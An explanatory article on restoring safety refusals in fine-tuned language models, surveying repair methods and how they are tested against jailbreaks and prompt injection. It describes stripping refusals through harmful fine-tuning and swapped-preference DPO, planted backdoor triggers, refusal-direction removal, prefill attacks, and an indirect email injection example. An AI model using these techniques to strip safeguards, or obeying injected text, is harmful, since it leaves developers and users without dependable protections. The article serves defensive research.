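# Does Restored Safety Hold? Testing Realigned Language Models Against Transfer Attacks and Prompt Injection

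## What is post-hoc alignment, and what is it meant to restore?

Post-hoc alignment, or realignment, is any procedure that restores safe behaviour to a language model after later training or editing has weakened it. That behaviour is mostly refusal. For example, a developer trains a chat model to decline requests for help with fraud or malware, but the model declines less often after someone else adapts it for their own purpose. Studies of realignment compare the original model, the damaged model, and the repaired model that realignment produces.

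Post-hoc alignment is needed in two settings. Some companies fine-tune their models on data that customers upload and run the results on their own servers, which makes the companies answerable for the output (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024, *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*). *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a provider who wants to host a model from an untrusted third party who may have deliberately removed its safety alignment.

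### How a model comes to refuse, and to stop refusing

A language model is a large mathematical function that turns a text into probabilities for what comes next. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The first round of training sets the weights so that the model continues ordinary text plausibly, but it gives the model no particular tendency to refuse requests. That tendency comes from alignment training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reviews the classic recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer begins with supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of good sample answers. For a harmful request, the good answer is a refusal. The developer then samples pairs of answers from the model, people mark the one they prefer in each pair, and a second network, the reward model, is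 trained to predict their choices. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

None of this installs a separate lock. The disposition to refuse sits in the same weights as the model's grammar and its knowledge of chemistry, and any later training can move it. Fine-tuning is such later training, on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. Each example has a system prompt $s$ (the developer's standing instructions), a user's input $u$ and a desired answer $a$, and the training looks for a change $\Delta\theta$ to the weights $\theta$ that minimises

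$$\sum_i -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta).$$

If no answer in the set is a refusal, nothing in that sum rewards keeping refusals.

Changing every weight takes a lot of hardware, so many people use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small addition to some of them. For a weight matrix $W$, the addition is the product of two thin matrices, $\Delta W = AB^{T}$. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, the two thin matrices hold 65,536 in total, about 0.4% as many. They form an adapter, which people can store, share, add or remove separately from the model.

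Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that a small amount of fine-tuning can damage a model's safety. They assembled 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, had GPT-4 grade the harm in each answer from 1 to 5, and reported the share of answers that scored 5. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, raised that share from 1.8% to 88.8% in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened safety. One pass over Alpaca, a popular collection of everyday instructions and answers, raised the share from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. Dolly, a similar collection, raised it from 0.6% to 12.1% in the Llama model. Qi and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The new training may overwrite the old, an effect known as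 catastrophic forgetting, or helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict, so that data rewarding only helpfulness shifts the balance.

Both models are old now, and harmless fine-tuning does not always weaken refusals. The size of the effect depends on the training settings. In the same experiments, larger learning rates (bigger steps in training) and smaller batches generally did more harm. Huang, Hu and colleagues saw hardly any rise in harmful answers when they fine-tuned an aligned Llama-2-7B on SST2, a set of sentences to label as positive or negative, but they had chosen a small learning rate partly because it limited that rise.

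### Training the model again

The obvious way to repair a damaged model is to train it further. In the simplest version, the defender collects harmful questions, pairs each with a safe answer and fine-tunes the model on the pairs. The damage was also done by fine-tuning, but on different data. Preference training adds to each pair an unsafe answer for the model to avoid. Zhang and colleagues test both versions.

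Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the preference method that recurs most in this literature. Rafailov and colleagues designed it to reach the goal of RLHF without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Their key step is algebraic. The model that best solves the RLHF problem implies a reward for every answer, namely $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Comparing two answers to the same prompt cancels that term, and what remains is a loss that one can minimise directly:

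$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, g(y_w)-\beta\, g(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad g(y)=\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one. In a safety repair, $y_w$ is a refusal and $y_l$ is a harmful answer. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is that probability under a frozen reference model, normally a copy from the start of this training, so $g(y)$ measures how much the log-probability of $y$ has risen since then. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, $\beta$ controls how tightly the training ties the model to the reference, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the data set $\mathcal{D}$. The training aims to make the refusal more probable, relative to the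 harmful answer, than it was under the reference model.

At the start of training, the model and the reference agree, so $g$ is 0 for both answers and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the refusal by 2 and lowers that of the harmful answer by 3, the inner bracket becomes $0.1\times(2+3)=0.5$. Then $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.62, and the loss falls to about 0.47. The pair also produces a smaller gradient than before, because DPO scales each pair's gradient by how wrongly the model still ranks the two answers.

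With $y_w$ and $y_l$ swapped, the same formula trains a model to comply. Zhang and colleagues did this to produce some of their damaged models.

People look for alternatives to retraining because a provider would have to repeat it on a large alignment set after every customer's job. Huang and colleagues add in their survey that retraining may also undo the customisation the customer paid for. One alternative is to confine the safety training to a LoRA adapter. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that such an adapter changes the weights in directions that barely overlap with those the model mainly uses. The similarity was typically below 0.1, where 0 means no overlap, while safety training that changes all the weights generally scored above 0.4. This would explain why the adapter can serve as a plug-in patch with little loss of other abilities.

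### Editing the weights

Other repairs go straight to the damaged weights and change them by calculation. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, exploit the fact that makers of open models often publish both a base model without alignment and a chat model with it. Subtracting one from the other, layer by layer, gives an alignment matrix

$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}},$$

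a record of what alignment changed. The repair takes the LoRA update $\Delta W$ from the harmful or harmless fine-tuning and projects it onto the space that $V$ spans, using $\hat{C} = V(V^{T}V)^{-1}V^{T}$. It then measures the similarity between $\Delta W$ and $\hat{C}\Delta W$. In layers where the similarity falls below a threshold $\tau$, the projected update replaces the original one. The other layers keep theirs.

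Suppose, in two dimensions, that alignment moved the weights only along the horizontal axis and fine-tuning later moved them by (3, 4). Projecting the fine-tuning update onto that axis gives (3, 0). The cosine of the angle between the update and its projection is 0.6, so the repair removes the vertical part if the threshold is 0.7 and leaves the update unchanged if it is 0.5. Llama-2-7B-Chat needed projection in about 11% of its layers and Llama-3-8B-Instruct in up to 35%. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation, that updates pointing away from $V$ cause the loss of safety, is a hypothesis. $V$ also contains everything else that turned a text predictor into an assistant, so it is an imprecise measure of safety.

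*A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models* (Yi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) merges a fine-tuned model with the original aligned model at the level of individual weights. It subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, which leaves a task vector containing all the changes that fine-tuning made. A mask with one value per entry in this vector determines which changes to keep, and the method adds these back to the original weights. Yi and colleagues train the mask by running DPO on safety preferences, without training the model itself. The method can also combine several fine-tuned models into one. *SafeMERGE* (2025) merges more coarsely, by selecting whole layers.

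*Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the learned mask with a rule. Its method, IRR (identify, remove, recalibrate), starts from the difference between an aligned and an unaligned model, much as Safe LoRA does. IRR treats a fine-tuning change as suspect if it moves a weight in the opposite direction from alignment. Among the weights with suspect changes, it picks those that most strongly affect the original model's probability of refusing and resets them to their original values. Some of the cancelled changes will have been useful for the customer's task, so IRR then adjusts the remaining ones to compensate.

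The replacement parts can also come from a model safer than the original. In *NLSR*, Yi, Zheng and colleagues build this reference model by taking the change that preference training made to a less aligned model and extending it beyond the aligned one. They then find the neurons in the reference model that contribute most to safe answers, and transplant them into the layers where the customised model has drifted from the reference.

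*Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) prunes weights instead, and needs no safe model for comparison. It runs harmful questions and answers (2,000 by default) through the damaged model and scores each weight by its absolute size times the size of the input that reaches it. A weight of 0.5 that receives an input of size 4 scores 2, while a weight of −1 that receives an input of size 1 scores 1. The 20% of weights with the highest scores are then set to zero. The main attraction is that the procedure is the same whatever the learning rate or length of the fine-tuning. But a weight that is active on harmful text may also be active on much other text. For a model fine-tuned on school mathematics, Huang and colleagues cut only 5%.

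### Steering the model while it runs

Steering leaves the weights as they are and intervenes in each answer. As a model processes a prompt, every layer produces a list of numbers, its activation $h$. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, describe the standard recipe. Record the activations at the end of prompts that the model refuses, do the same for prompts that it answers, average each group and subtract the second average from the first. The result is a refusal direction $r$. At run time, add it to the activation at chosen layers:

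$$h' = h + \lambda r.$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the steering strength. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) uses the same formula to steer towards refusal when $\lambda$ is positive and towards compliance when it is negative.

A fixed push affects every prompt, so it can also cause over-refusal, where the model declines harmless requests. Sheng and colleagues give the example of a steered model declining to name the creator of Superman. Some methods therefore apply the push only when the activation resembles those of known malicious prompts. AlphaSteer learns a matrix $\Delta$ that makes $\Delta h$ close to zero for harmless prompts and close to $r$ for malicious ones, then adds $\lambda\Delta h$ instead of $\lambda r$.

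Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, object that steering also slows the model down and needs tuning for each model. Their method, SPECTRA, writes the original model's refusal direction into the damaged weights:

$$W' = W + \alpha\, r r^{T}\tilde{W},$$

where $\tilde{W}$ is the part of $W$ most active on harmful prompts and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Multiply both sides by an input, and the new output equals the old one plus some multiple of $r$. The multiple depends on how far the old output lies in the region typical of harmful prompts. This edit of the weights is thus a conditional form of steering, and the line between the two kinds of repair is thinner than their names suggest.

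### What an attacker sends, and from where

Suppose an assistant reads and writes email for a company's staff. Its developer has trained it to refuse to write messages in another person's name and instructed it to deal only with email.

A plain request is a harmful request made without disguise, such as an employee openly asking the model to write a message to the team that pretends to be from the manager. A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The employee's request becomes a jailbreak if the employee disguises it, perhaps as fiction, and the model writes the message.

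A prompt injection is an input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. It is direct when the attacker types it in. An employee who gets the assistant to ignore the email-only rule and write limericks has performed a direct injection, even though developers don't train models to refuse limericks as such. An injection is indirect when it arrives in something the model reads. For example, a stranger sends the employee an email containing a line that tells the assistant to end every summary with the word "pineapple". The employee, who is the victim here, makes a legitimate request for a summary of the inbox, and the summary ends with "pineapple".

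Writers use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" in different ways. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) separates the terms much as above but allows that a jailbreak can be a kind of prompt injection, or its goal. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) complains that people keep writing "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. On another page of his weblog, *adversarial machine learning*, he faults the US standards agency NIST for classifying jailbreaks as direct injection. Anyone comparing published success rates should check which attack each rate describes.

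A transfer attack can be either, but it is developed on one model and used on another. The employee works out a disguise at home on a freely downloadable model, the source, where failed attempts have no consequences and nobody is watching, and then uses the finished text on the company's assistant, the target.

How much an attacker can do depends on their access to the target model. An attacker with full access to the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt make a harmful answer more likely, and can also edit the model. Chhabra and colleagues cite an earlier result that deleting the refusal direction from the weights, the reverse of their own repair, produces a lasting jailbreak. Steering doesn't protect against this attacker, who can run the model without it. An attacker with only query access can send prompts and see the answers. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang distinguish an ordinary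 user with this access from an adversary who submits many queries and uses the responses to improve the attack. An attacker with no contact with the target before the attack has to prepare elsewhere. The stranger who sends the email may be in that position, with only one attempt and no view of the summary.

### Counting refusals and successful attacks

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts, or of harmful goals, for which a judge finds that the attack achieved its aim. The judge may be a person, a classifier or another language model.

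Suppose the email assistant receives 200 plain requests for messages in someone else's name and declines 190, a refusal rate of 95%. Hsu and colleagues compute ASR by searching for refusal keywords and counting every answer without a refusal as a success, which would give an ASR of 5% here. A judge who reads the other ten answers and finds four of them useless to a forger would count only six successes, for an ASR of 3%.

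Now suppose an attacker picks 50 forged messages as goals and tries four disguises on each, again making 200 attempts. Thirty succeed, so the ASR per attempt is 15%. If those thirty successes cover 20 different messages, the ASR per goal is 40%. Both rates come from the same 200 attempts, so readers can't tell which one is being reported unless the writer states what was counted.

Researchers usually test a repair in a way that resembles the first calculation. Zhang and colleagues ask their models 1,900 unsafe questions, Huang and colleagues score Antidote on 1,000 harmful instructions, and the main safety score for NLSR also uses harmful queries. Wu and colleagues go further by scoring jailbreaks separately, as do Chhabra and colleagues by including attacks that adapt to the model under test.

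An experiment by Qi and colleagues shows that testing a model only on plain requests can miss unsafe behavior. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples that each included three extra words, and on 100 examples of refusing harmful requests that lacked those words. On plain requests, the resulting model gave answers of the worst grade 4.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% for the original model. When the three words were added to each request, the rate rose to 63.3%. Qi and colleagues planted this trigger deliberately, and a genuine attempt to restore safety would not. But attackers don't send plain requests to a genuinely repaired model either, so testing it on plain requests doesn't show whether its refusals hold against attacks.

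## How well does realignment work on plain harmful requests?

Realignment usually works on plain harmful requests. Several research groups brought a damaged model's refusals back to roughly their original level with fifty training examples or fewer. But the result depends on the training data and on how safe the model was originally, and some repairs made a barely damaged model worse.

### Six methods of damage and repair

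Zhang and colleagues compared six training methods, first for damaging a model and then for repairing it. They used four open chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights: Meta's Llama 3.1, Google's Gemma 2, Zhipu AI's GLM-4 and a model from the French company Mistral. Four of the methods (LoRA, QLoRA, AdaLoRA and IA3) train a model to imitate sample answers by learning only a small number of new values. The other two, DPO and odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), train it on pairs of better and worse answers.

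To damage the models, Zhang and colleagues collected 390 harmful questions in 13 categories and paired each with a harmful answer and a refusal. They repaired the damaged versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 with different data, because a provider who receives a stranger's model doesn't know which data damaged it. The repair used public preference data, either 950 examples from safe-rlhf covering 19 categories of harm or 500 from hh-rlhf covering 10.

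The test used 1,900 harmful questions from four public sets, minus any that closely resembled the training questions. Three language models (two versions of Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini) classified each answer as safe or unsafe by majority vote. The unsafety score is the share of questions that received an unsafe answer. Human labels matched the majority vote on 84% of 200 answers, but those answers came from original and damaged models, not repaired ones.

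The original models' scores ranged from 0.02 for Gemma 2 to 0.53 for Mistral, with GLM-4 at 0.25 and Llama 3.1 at 0.35. Of the six methods, ORPO did the most damage, raising the average score from 0.29 to 0.75. It was also the only one that seriously weakened Gemma 2's safety, raising its score to 0.80, compared with 0.23 after DPO and at most 0.11 after any of the imitation methods. LoRA needed the least data, with thirteen examples, one per category, enough to substantially weaken the safety of the other three models.

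DPO was the best repair method overall. On Llama 3.1 it reduced unsafety more than any other method, except where LoRA or QLoRA had caused the damage. It also caused the largest drop in the model's general ability, which Zhang and colleagues measured with exam questions, school mathematics, reading comprehension and everyday physical reasoning. Gemma 2 kept its general ability, but when ORPO had caused the damage, even the repairs that worked only partly restored its safety.

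The choice of dataset also affected the results. With hh-rlhf, the imitation methods lowered the unsafety of Llama models damaged by LoRA, QLoRA or AdaLoRA by no more than 0.20. Zhang and colleagues attribute the better results with safe-rlhf to its larger size and wider range of categories.

### Why DPO repairs better and ORPO damages better

ORPO adds a preference term to ordinary fine-tuning:

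$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_w)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}}.$$

The first term falls as the model becomes more likely to produce the preferred answer $y_w$ word for word. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, falls as the odds of $y_w$ rise relative to those of the rejected answer $y_l$, so ORPO also teaches the model what to avoid. An answer with probability $P$ has odds $P/(1-P)$.

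The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities. In the worked example above, where the gap widened by 5, the loss would be the same if the preferred answer's log-probability had *fallen* by 1 and the rejected answer's by 6. An attacker who uses DPO can thus make refusals less likely without making any harmful answer more likely.

Zhang and colleagues saw signs of this inside Gemma 2. They gave the model one harmful question and used the logit lens, a technique that shows which words a model's intermediate layers favour. The late layers of the original model favoured apologetic words. After DPO damage they favoured hesitant words such as "not" and "sure", and after ORPO damage they favoured words that belong in the harmful answer.

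Repair data differ from attack data. The attack data pair distinct harmful answers with refusals that all sound alike, so the model has a fixed pattern to unlearn and something definite to imitate. In public safety datasets, both answers in a pair vary, and the preferred one only has to be more benign than the other. Zhang and colleagues argue that imitating the preferred answers fits the model to their surface wording, whereas training with DPO teaches it what separates the safer answer from the less safe one, which carries over better to new prompts.

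This explanation is after the fact, but another of their results fits it. When they repaired Llama 3.1 with ORPO, training on the attack data itself, with the preferred and rejected answers swapped, worked better than training on either public collection. The uniform refusals may have suited ORPO, but the attack data also share categories with the test questions, which could explain the advantage just as well.

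### When a repair makes a model less safe

Further safety training sometimes made models less safe. This happened with Llama models damaged by IA3 or DPO, the methods that had harmed Llama least. It also happened when Zhang and colleagues used LoRA, QLoRA or ORPO to realign versions of Gemma 2 that had resisted the damage. One possible reason is that the preferred answers in these datasets may still say more than a strict model would.

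In *Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models*, a February 2025 conference paper, Gong, Ran and colleagues found the same problem after harmless fine-tuning. Training Llama 2 on 1,000 mathematics problems raised its ASR on harmful queries by 8 percentage points. They then trained it on 1,000 harmful instructions with safe answers, which left its ASR almost 59 points above the original model's. The model also lost its gains in mathematics and scored 14 points below the original. Beaver, which its developers had trained with a safety-focused form of RLHF, got worse too, while a Mistral model improved. A provider that safety-trains every customer's model as a precaution could therefore weaken some of them.

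Gong and colleagues' own method avoids this on Llama 2 and Beaver. It uses no sample answers. Instead, it trains the damaged model until it represents harmful instructions internally as the original did, by minimising

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d\big(e_i,\,e_i^{0}\big),$$

where $e_i$ is the damaged model's representation of the $i$-th harmful instruction, $e_i^{0}$ is the original model's representation and $d$ is a measure of distance. Fifty instructions were enough. After the mathematics training, this repair returned Llama 2 to its original ASR and kept most of what it had learned. After a harmful fine-tuning attack that had raised the ASR by 88 points, it brought the rate down to 0%, while training on 1,000 safe answers left it 62 points above the original. On Mistral, the safe answers worked better. Gong and colleagues put this down to Mistral's limited original alignment, which gives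 the method less to restore.

### Repeated rounds of damage and repair

A model that circulates online may go through several rounds of damage and repair. Zhang and colleagues put Llama 3.1 through five, using ORPO for both. With safe-rlhf as the repair data, every repair lowered the unsafety score considerably. Both damage and repair became less effective over the rounds, though, as the damaged model's score gradually fell and the repaired model's gradually rose. General ability declined modestly. With hh-rlhf, the first repair lowered the score only from 0.74 to 0.63, and in later rounds the repaired model's score settled at about 0.77. Even repairing with the attack data, with the answers swapped, didn't return the model to where it had been.

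Gong and colleagues ran three rounds of attack and repair, using their own repair method and a small harmful dataset. The attacks gradually became less effective, and the method could still repair Llama 2 and Beaver after the third round. It uses the original model's representations as a fixed target in every round, whereas ORPO has no reference model. This fixed target may help prevent drift, but the two experiments also differ in their models, attack methods and number of rounds.

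### Repair with ten examples

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how little safety data a repair needs. Guo and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 examples. With GPT-4o mini as judge, the resulting models had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% on HEx-PHI, Qi and colleagues' set of harmful instructions. Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned all the weights on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca. The ASR rose to 85.7% for the Llama version trained on 256 safety examples and to 59.6% for the one trained on about 10,000.

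Ten safety examples brought the ASR back to 0% in both model families. After fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples, fifty were enough.

The damage in this experiment was unusually severe. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports comparatively modest harm from ordinary harmless data in its setting. Guo and colleagues also saw much less damage when they fine-tuned with LoRA, where the same 100 examples raised the ASR of the two Llama versions to 24.5% and 11.0%.

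Full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples also ruined much of the models' general ability. The two Llama versions scored about 31% and 28% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. The repair made them refuse again but raised their MMLU scores by at most 2 points. The LoRA versions still scored 63% to 65%, and the repair did not lower their scores. Repair most harmed the models with 10,000 safety examples and full fine-tuning, whose reading comprehension scores fell by about 11 points in Llama and 13 in Qwen.

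### Repair with one example

Another group, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, cut the repair data to a single question and refusal. They searched a pool of 256 such pairs for the one that best satisfied two aims. On harmful requests, the repaired model should behave like the original $\theta_0$. On the customer's task, it should behave like the fine-tuned model $\theta^*$. Leaving out a regularising term, the search minimises

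$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\,D(\pi_{\theta_0}\,\|\,\pi_{\theta})+\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\,D(\pi_{\theta^*}\,\|\,\pi_{\theta}),$$

where $\theta$ is the model after training on the chosen pair and $D$ measures how far its predicted probabilities differ from those of the model it should resemble. The winning pair was a question about getting past security checks and a two-sentence refusal. Ten passes over this pair took a minute or two of computing time.

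The experiments covered several kinds of malicious training data:

- *Harmful examples* were 100 harmful questions with harmful answers.
- *Backdoor* data taught the model to comply with harmful requests when a planted trigger was present.
- *Poisoned repair* data included the very question that the defender would later use, paired with a harmful answer.
- *Disguised answers* began with a refusal before complying, or complied and then added a misleading ending.

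The table gives the ASR on HEx-PHI before and after the repair, as judged by a classifier.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 (original: 1.5%) | Mistral (original: 23.6%) | Qwen2.5 (original: 12.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 95.5% → 0.0% | 98.5% → 16.4% | 98.8% → 10.0% |
| Backdoor, trigger present | 92.7% → 0.0% | 82.4% → 18.2% | 92.7% → 10.6% |
| Poisoned repair | 95.8% → 0.0% | 98.5% → 16.4% | 100.0% → 10.3% |
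| Refusal, then harmful answer | 96.4% → 0.0% | 100.0% → 19.2% | 100.0% → 11.0% |
| Harmful answer, then misleading ending | 98.3% → 0.0% | 100.0% → 22.8% | 100.0% → 11.6% |

The backdoor result is the most encouraging because the repair example disabled the trigger without containing it. But "fully restored" means different things for different models. Llama stopped complying with harmful requests altogether, while Mistral and Qwen returned to slightly below their original compliance rates, so the repaired Mistral model still complied with about one harmful request in six. GPT-4.1's compliance rate fell from 96.4% to 0%, though OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least ten examples.

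The choice of example affects how much safety is restored. On a damaged Llama 2, a refusal about malware lowered the ASR from 95.2% to 16.4%, and one about personal financial advice lowered it to 15.2%, while general refusals lowered it to 0.3% or less. Using more examples added little safety and noticeably reduced performance on the customer's task. In a related experiment, *Safety at One Shot* applied the correction directly to the weights at different strengths. The model still gave many harmful answers at up to about 0.8 times the standard strength, and it over-refused beyond 1.2 times.

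### Why the safety knowledge probably survived

A single question about computer security can't teach a model to refuse requests for help with fraud or violence. If training on that question restores those refusals, the model must already have had some way of recognising such requests as harmful. The repaired models also kept their scores on database queries, mathematics and summaries, so they hadn't learned to refuse everything.

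*Safety at One Shot* offers a mathematical reason why one example can be so effective. Each training example produces a gradient, the direction in which it pushes the weights. For a safety example, the 20 strongest components of this gradient accounted for 86% to 95% of its squared size, depending on the model. The directions for a single general refusal also overlapped heavily with those for the whole pool, with similarity scores from 0.75 to 0.94, where 1 means complete overlap. Different refusals thus push the model in much the same direction, so training on one can have much the same effect as training on many.

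Guo and colleagues restored refusals without changing the weights by making the model begin each answer with a fixed apology, such as "I'm sorry". Among the Llama versions damaged by 100 Alpaca examples, this lowered the ASR from 85.7% to 34.85% in the one trained on 256 safety examples and from 59.6% to 2.12% in the one trained on 10,000. Because the apology doesn't indicate which requests are harmful, Guo and colleagues conclude that the damaged models could still recognise harmful requests but no longer reliably refused them as a result.

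The prefix result alone doesn't establish that much, because a model that has just apologised may well decline a harmless request too. The argument needs the same test on harmless requests. The larger improvement in the model with more safety training still suggests that something from that training had survived.

Guo and colleagues also looked inside the model. At each layer $\ell$, they used the logit lens to compute a margin,

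$$m_\ell = \max_{t\in R} z_\ell(t)-\max_{t\in C} z_\ell(t),$$

where $z_\ell(t)$ is the score that the layer gives to word $t$ as the start of the answer, $R$ is a set of words typical of refusals and $C$ a set typical of compliance. A positive margin favours refusal. In the damaged model, the scores for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers. The scores for compliance words rose earlier and ended higher, so the margin never became positive. The refusal signal was still there but had lost the contest.

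To test for cause and effect, the researchers replaced one layer's activations in the damaged model with those of the safe model. The effect grew with depth, and replacing the last layer's output restored 96.9% of the safe model's margin. That last swap almost guarantees the safe model's result, because only a final rescaling and the conversion into word scores come after it. The gradual growth with depth is better evidence that late layers determine the outcome.

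### Reactivating safety in specialised models

In *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, Li, Si and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion by removing parts of reasoning models, which further training has taught to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They scored the parts of each network by their importance for reasoning and for safety, then removed those in the top 40% for reasoning but outside the top 30% for safety. The models then gave clearly fewer harmful answers, while removing a random 20% made no difference.

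Removing parts of a network can't add knowledge about safety. Li and colleagues infer that the models had kept a safety mechanism that overactive reasoning was masking. Another possibility is that the pruned models were less able to write a harmful answer, and a judge would also score a failed attempt as safe.

The SafeReAct repair method trains a LoRA adapter so that the full model's activations on harmful prompts resemble those of the pruned model when it is reminded to be safe. A second objective keeps the full model's activations on reasoning problems unchanged. The method needs neither sample refusals nor an aligned original model, so it can be applied to models that never had one.

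SafeReAct lowered the rate of harmful responses to JailbreakBench requests in four reasoning models from 23–45% to 0% or 1%. Their scores on two mathematics tests fell by at most 2 points. By comparison, retraining with SafeChain, a set of more than 50,000 safety examples, left harmful rates of 7% to 27% and lowered school mathematics scores by 13 to 25 points. SafeReAct also lowered the harmful rate from 66% to 6% in a medical model and from 47% to 3% in a financial model. Refusals of harmless prompts rose by no more than 2 points, to at most 4%.

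These numbers probably overstate the benefit of realignment somewhat, because Li and colleagues used JailbreakBench results to choose how much to prune and prompts from AdvBench, their second benchmark, to decide which parts to keep. On a third set, XSTest, harmful response rates fell from 8–27% to 2–5%.

### Which attacks the repaired models faced

None of these five studies reports testing its repaired models against jailbreaks or prompt injection. Zhang and colleagues call jailbreaks "orthogonal to our work" in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, and Li and colleagues used JailbreakBench only as a source of plain requests.

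| Study | Repaired models | Attacks other than plain requests | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, *The Art of (Mis)alignment* | Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 | Renewed harmful fine-tuning over five rounds (Llama 3.1 only) | No |
| Gong and colleagues | Llama 2 and 3, Beaver, Mistral, Qwen2 | Renewed harmful fine-tuning over three rounds (Llama 2, Beaver and Mistral) | No |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 | None | No |
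| Zhang and colleagues, *Safety at One Shot* | Llama 2 and 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5, GPT-4.1 | A trigger planted before the repair (Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5) | No |
| Li and colleagues | Reasoning, medical and financial models | None | No |

The evidence that safety knowledge survives damage is also a reason to run these missing tests. If refusal and compliance compete inside a model, and opening its response with a short apology can lead it to refuse, then a different opening may lead it to comply, which is what a prefill attack attempts.

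Even scores on plain harmful requests aren't directly comparable across papers. The original Llama 3.1 gave unsafe answers to 35% of the questions in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, but its attack success rate was 6.2% in the experiments of Guo and colleagues and 1.5% in *Safety at One Shot*. Those two attack success rates both come from the HEx-PHI benchmark, but with different judges. A repaired model's score is therefore hard to interpret without the original model's score from the same test.

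## How should a repaired model be tested and scored?

Testers should give the original, damaged and repaired models the same test and report all three scores. The damaged model's score shows how much there was to repair, and the original's shows what a full repair would achieve.

The same test means the same prompts, judge, system prompt, sampling settings and maximum answer length. Small differences in these can change the score more than the repair does. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found that changing only the length of the answers could move ASR by up to 30% when the judge searched for refusal phrases.

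A test run through a company's service may score the model and the company's filters together. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on everyday instructions and got fewer harmful answers than before, the reverse of what they saw in open models. They suspect that OpenAI applies extra moderation during the fine-tuning or afterwards.

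### The recovered share

The three scores can be condensed into one number, the share of the damage that the repair undid:

$$\text{recovered share}=\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{damaged}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{repaired}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{damaged}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{original}}}$$

A share of 0% means the repair changed nothing, and 100% means the model is back at its original rate. The share is negative if the repair made a damaged model worse.

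Testers need to compute the share separately for plain requests and for each attack. Suppose they send a model 200 plain requests and 200 jailbreaks of one kind:

| | Original ASR | Damaged ASR | Repaired ASR | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 5% | 85% | 9% | 95% |
| Jailbreak | 40% | 90% | 80% | 20% |
| Both together | 22.5% | 87.5% | 44.5% | 66% |

The pooled figure of 66% describes neither result. It would also change if the testers sent more prompts of one kind.

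A high recovered share can mislead when the original model was not very safe itself. The repaired Mistral model in *Safety at One Shot* has a recovered share of 110%, but it still complied with about one harmful request in six. Strong attacks cause the same problem even when the original model was well trained. If a jailbreak succeeds against the original 90% of the time, it also succeeds 90% of the time against a fully recovered model.

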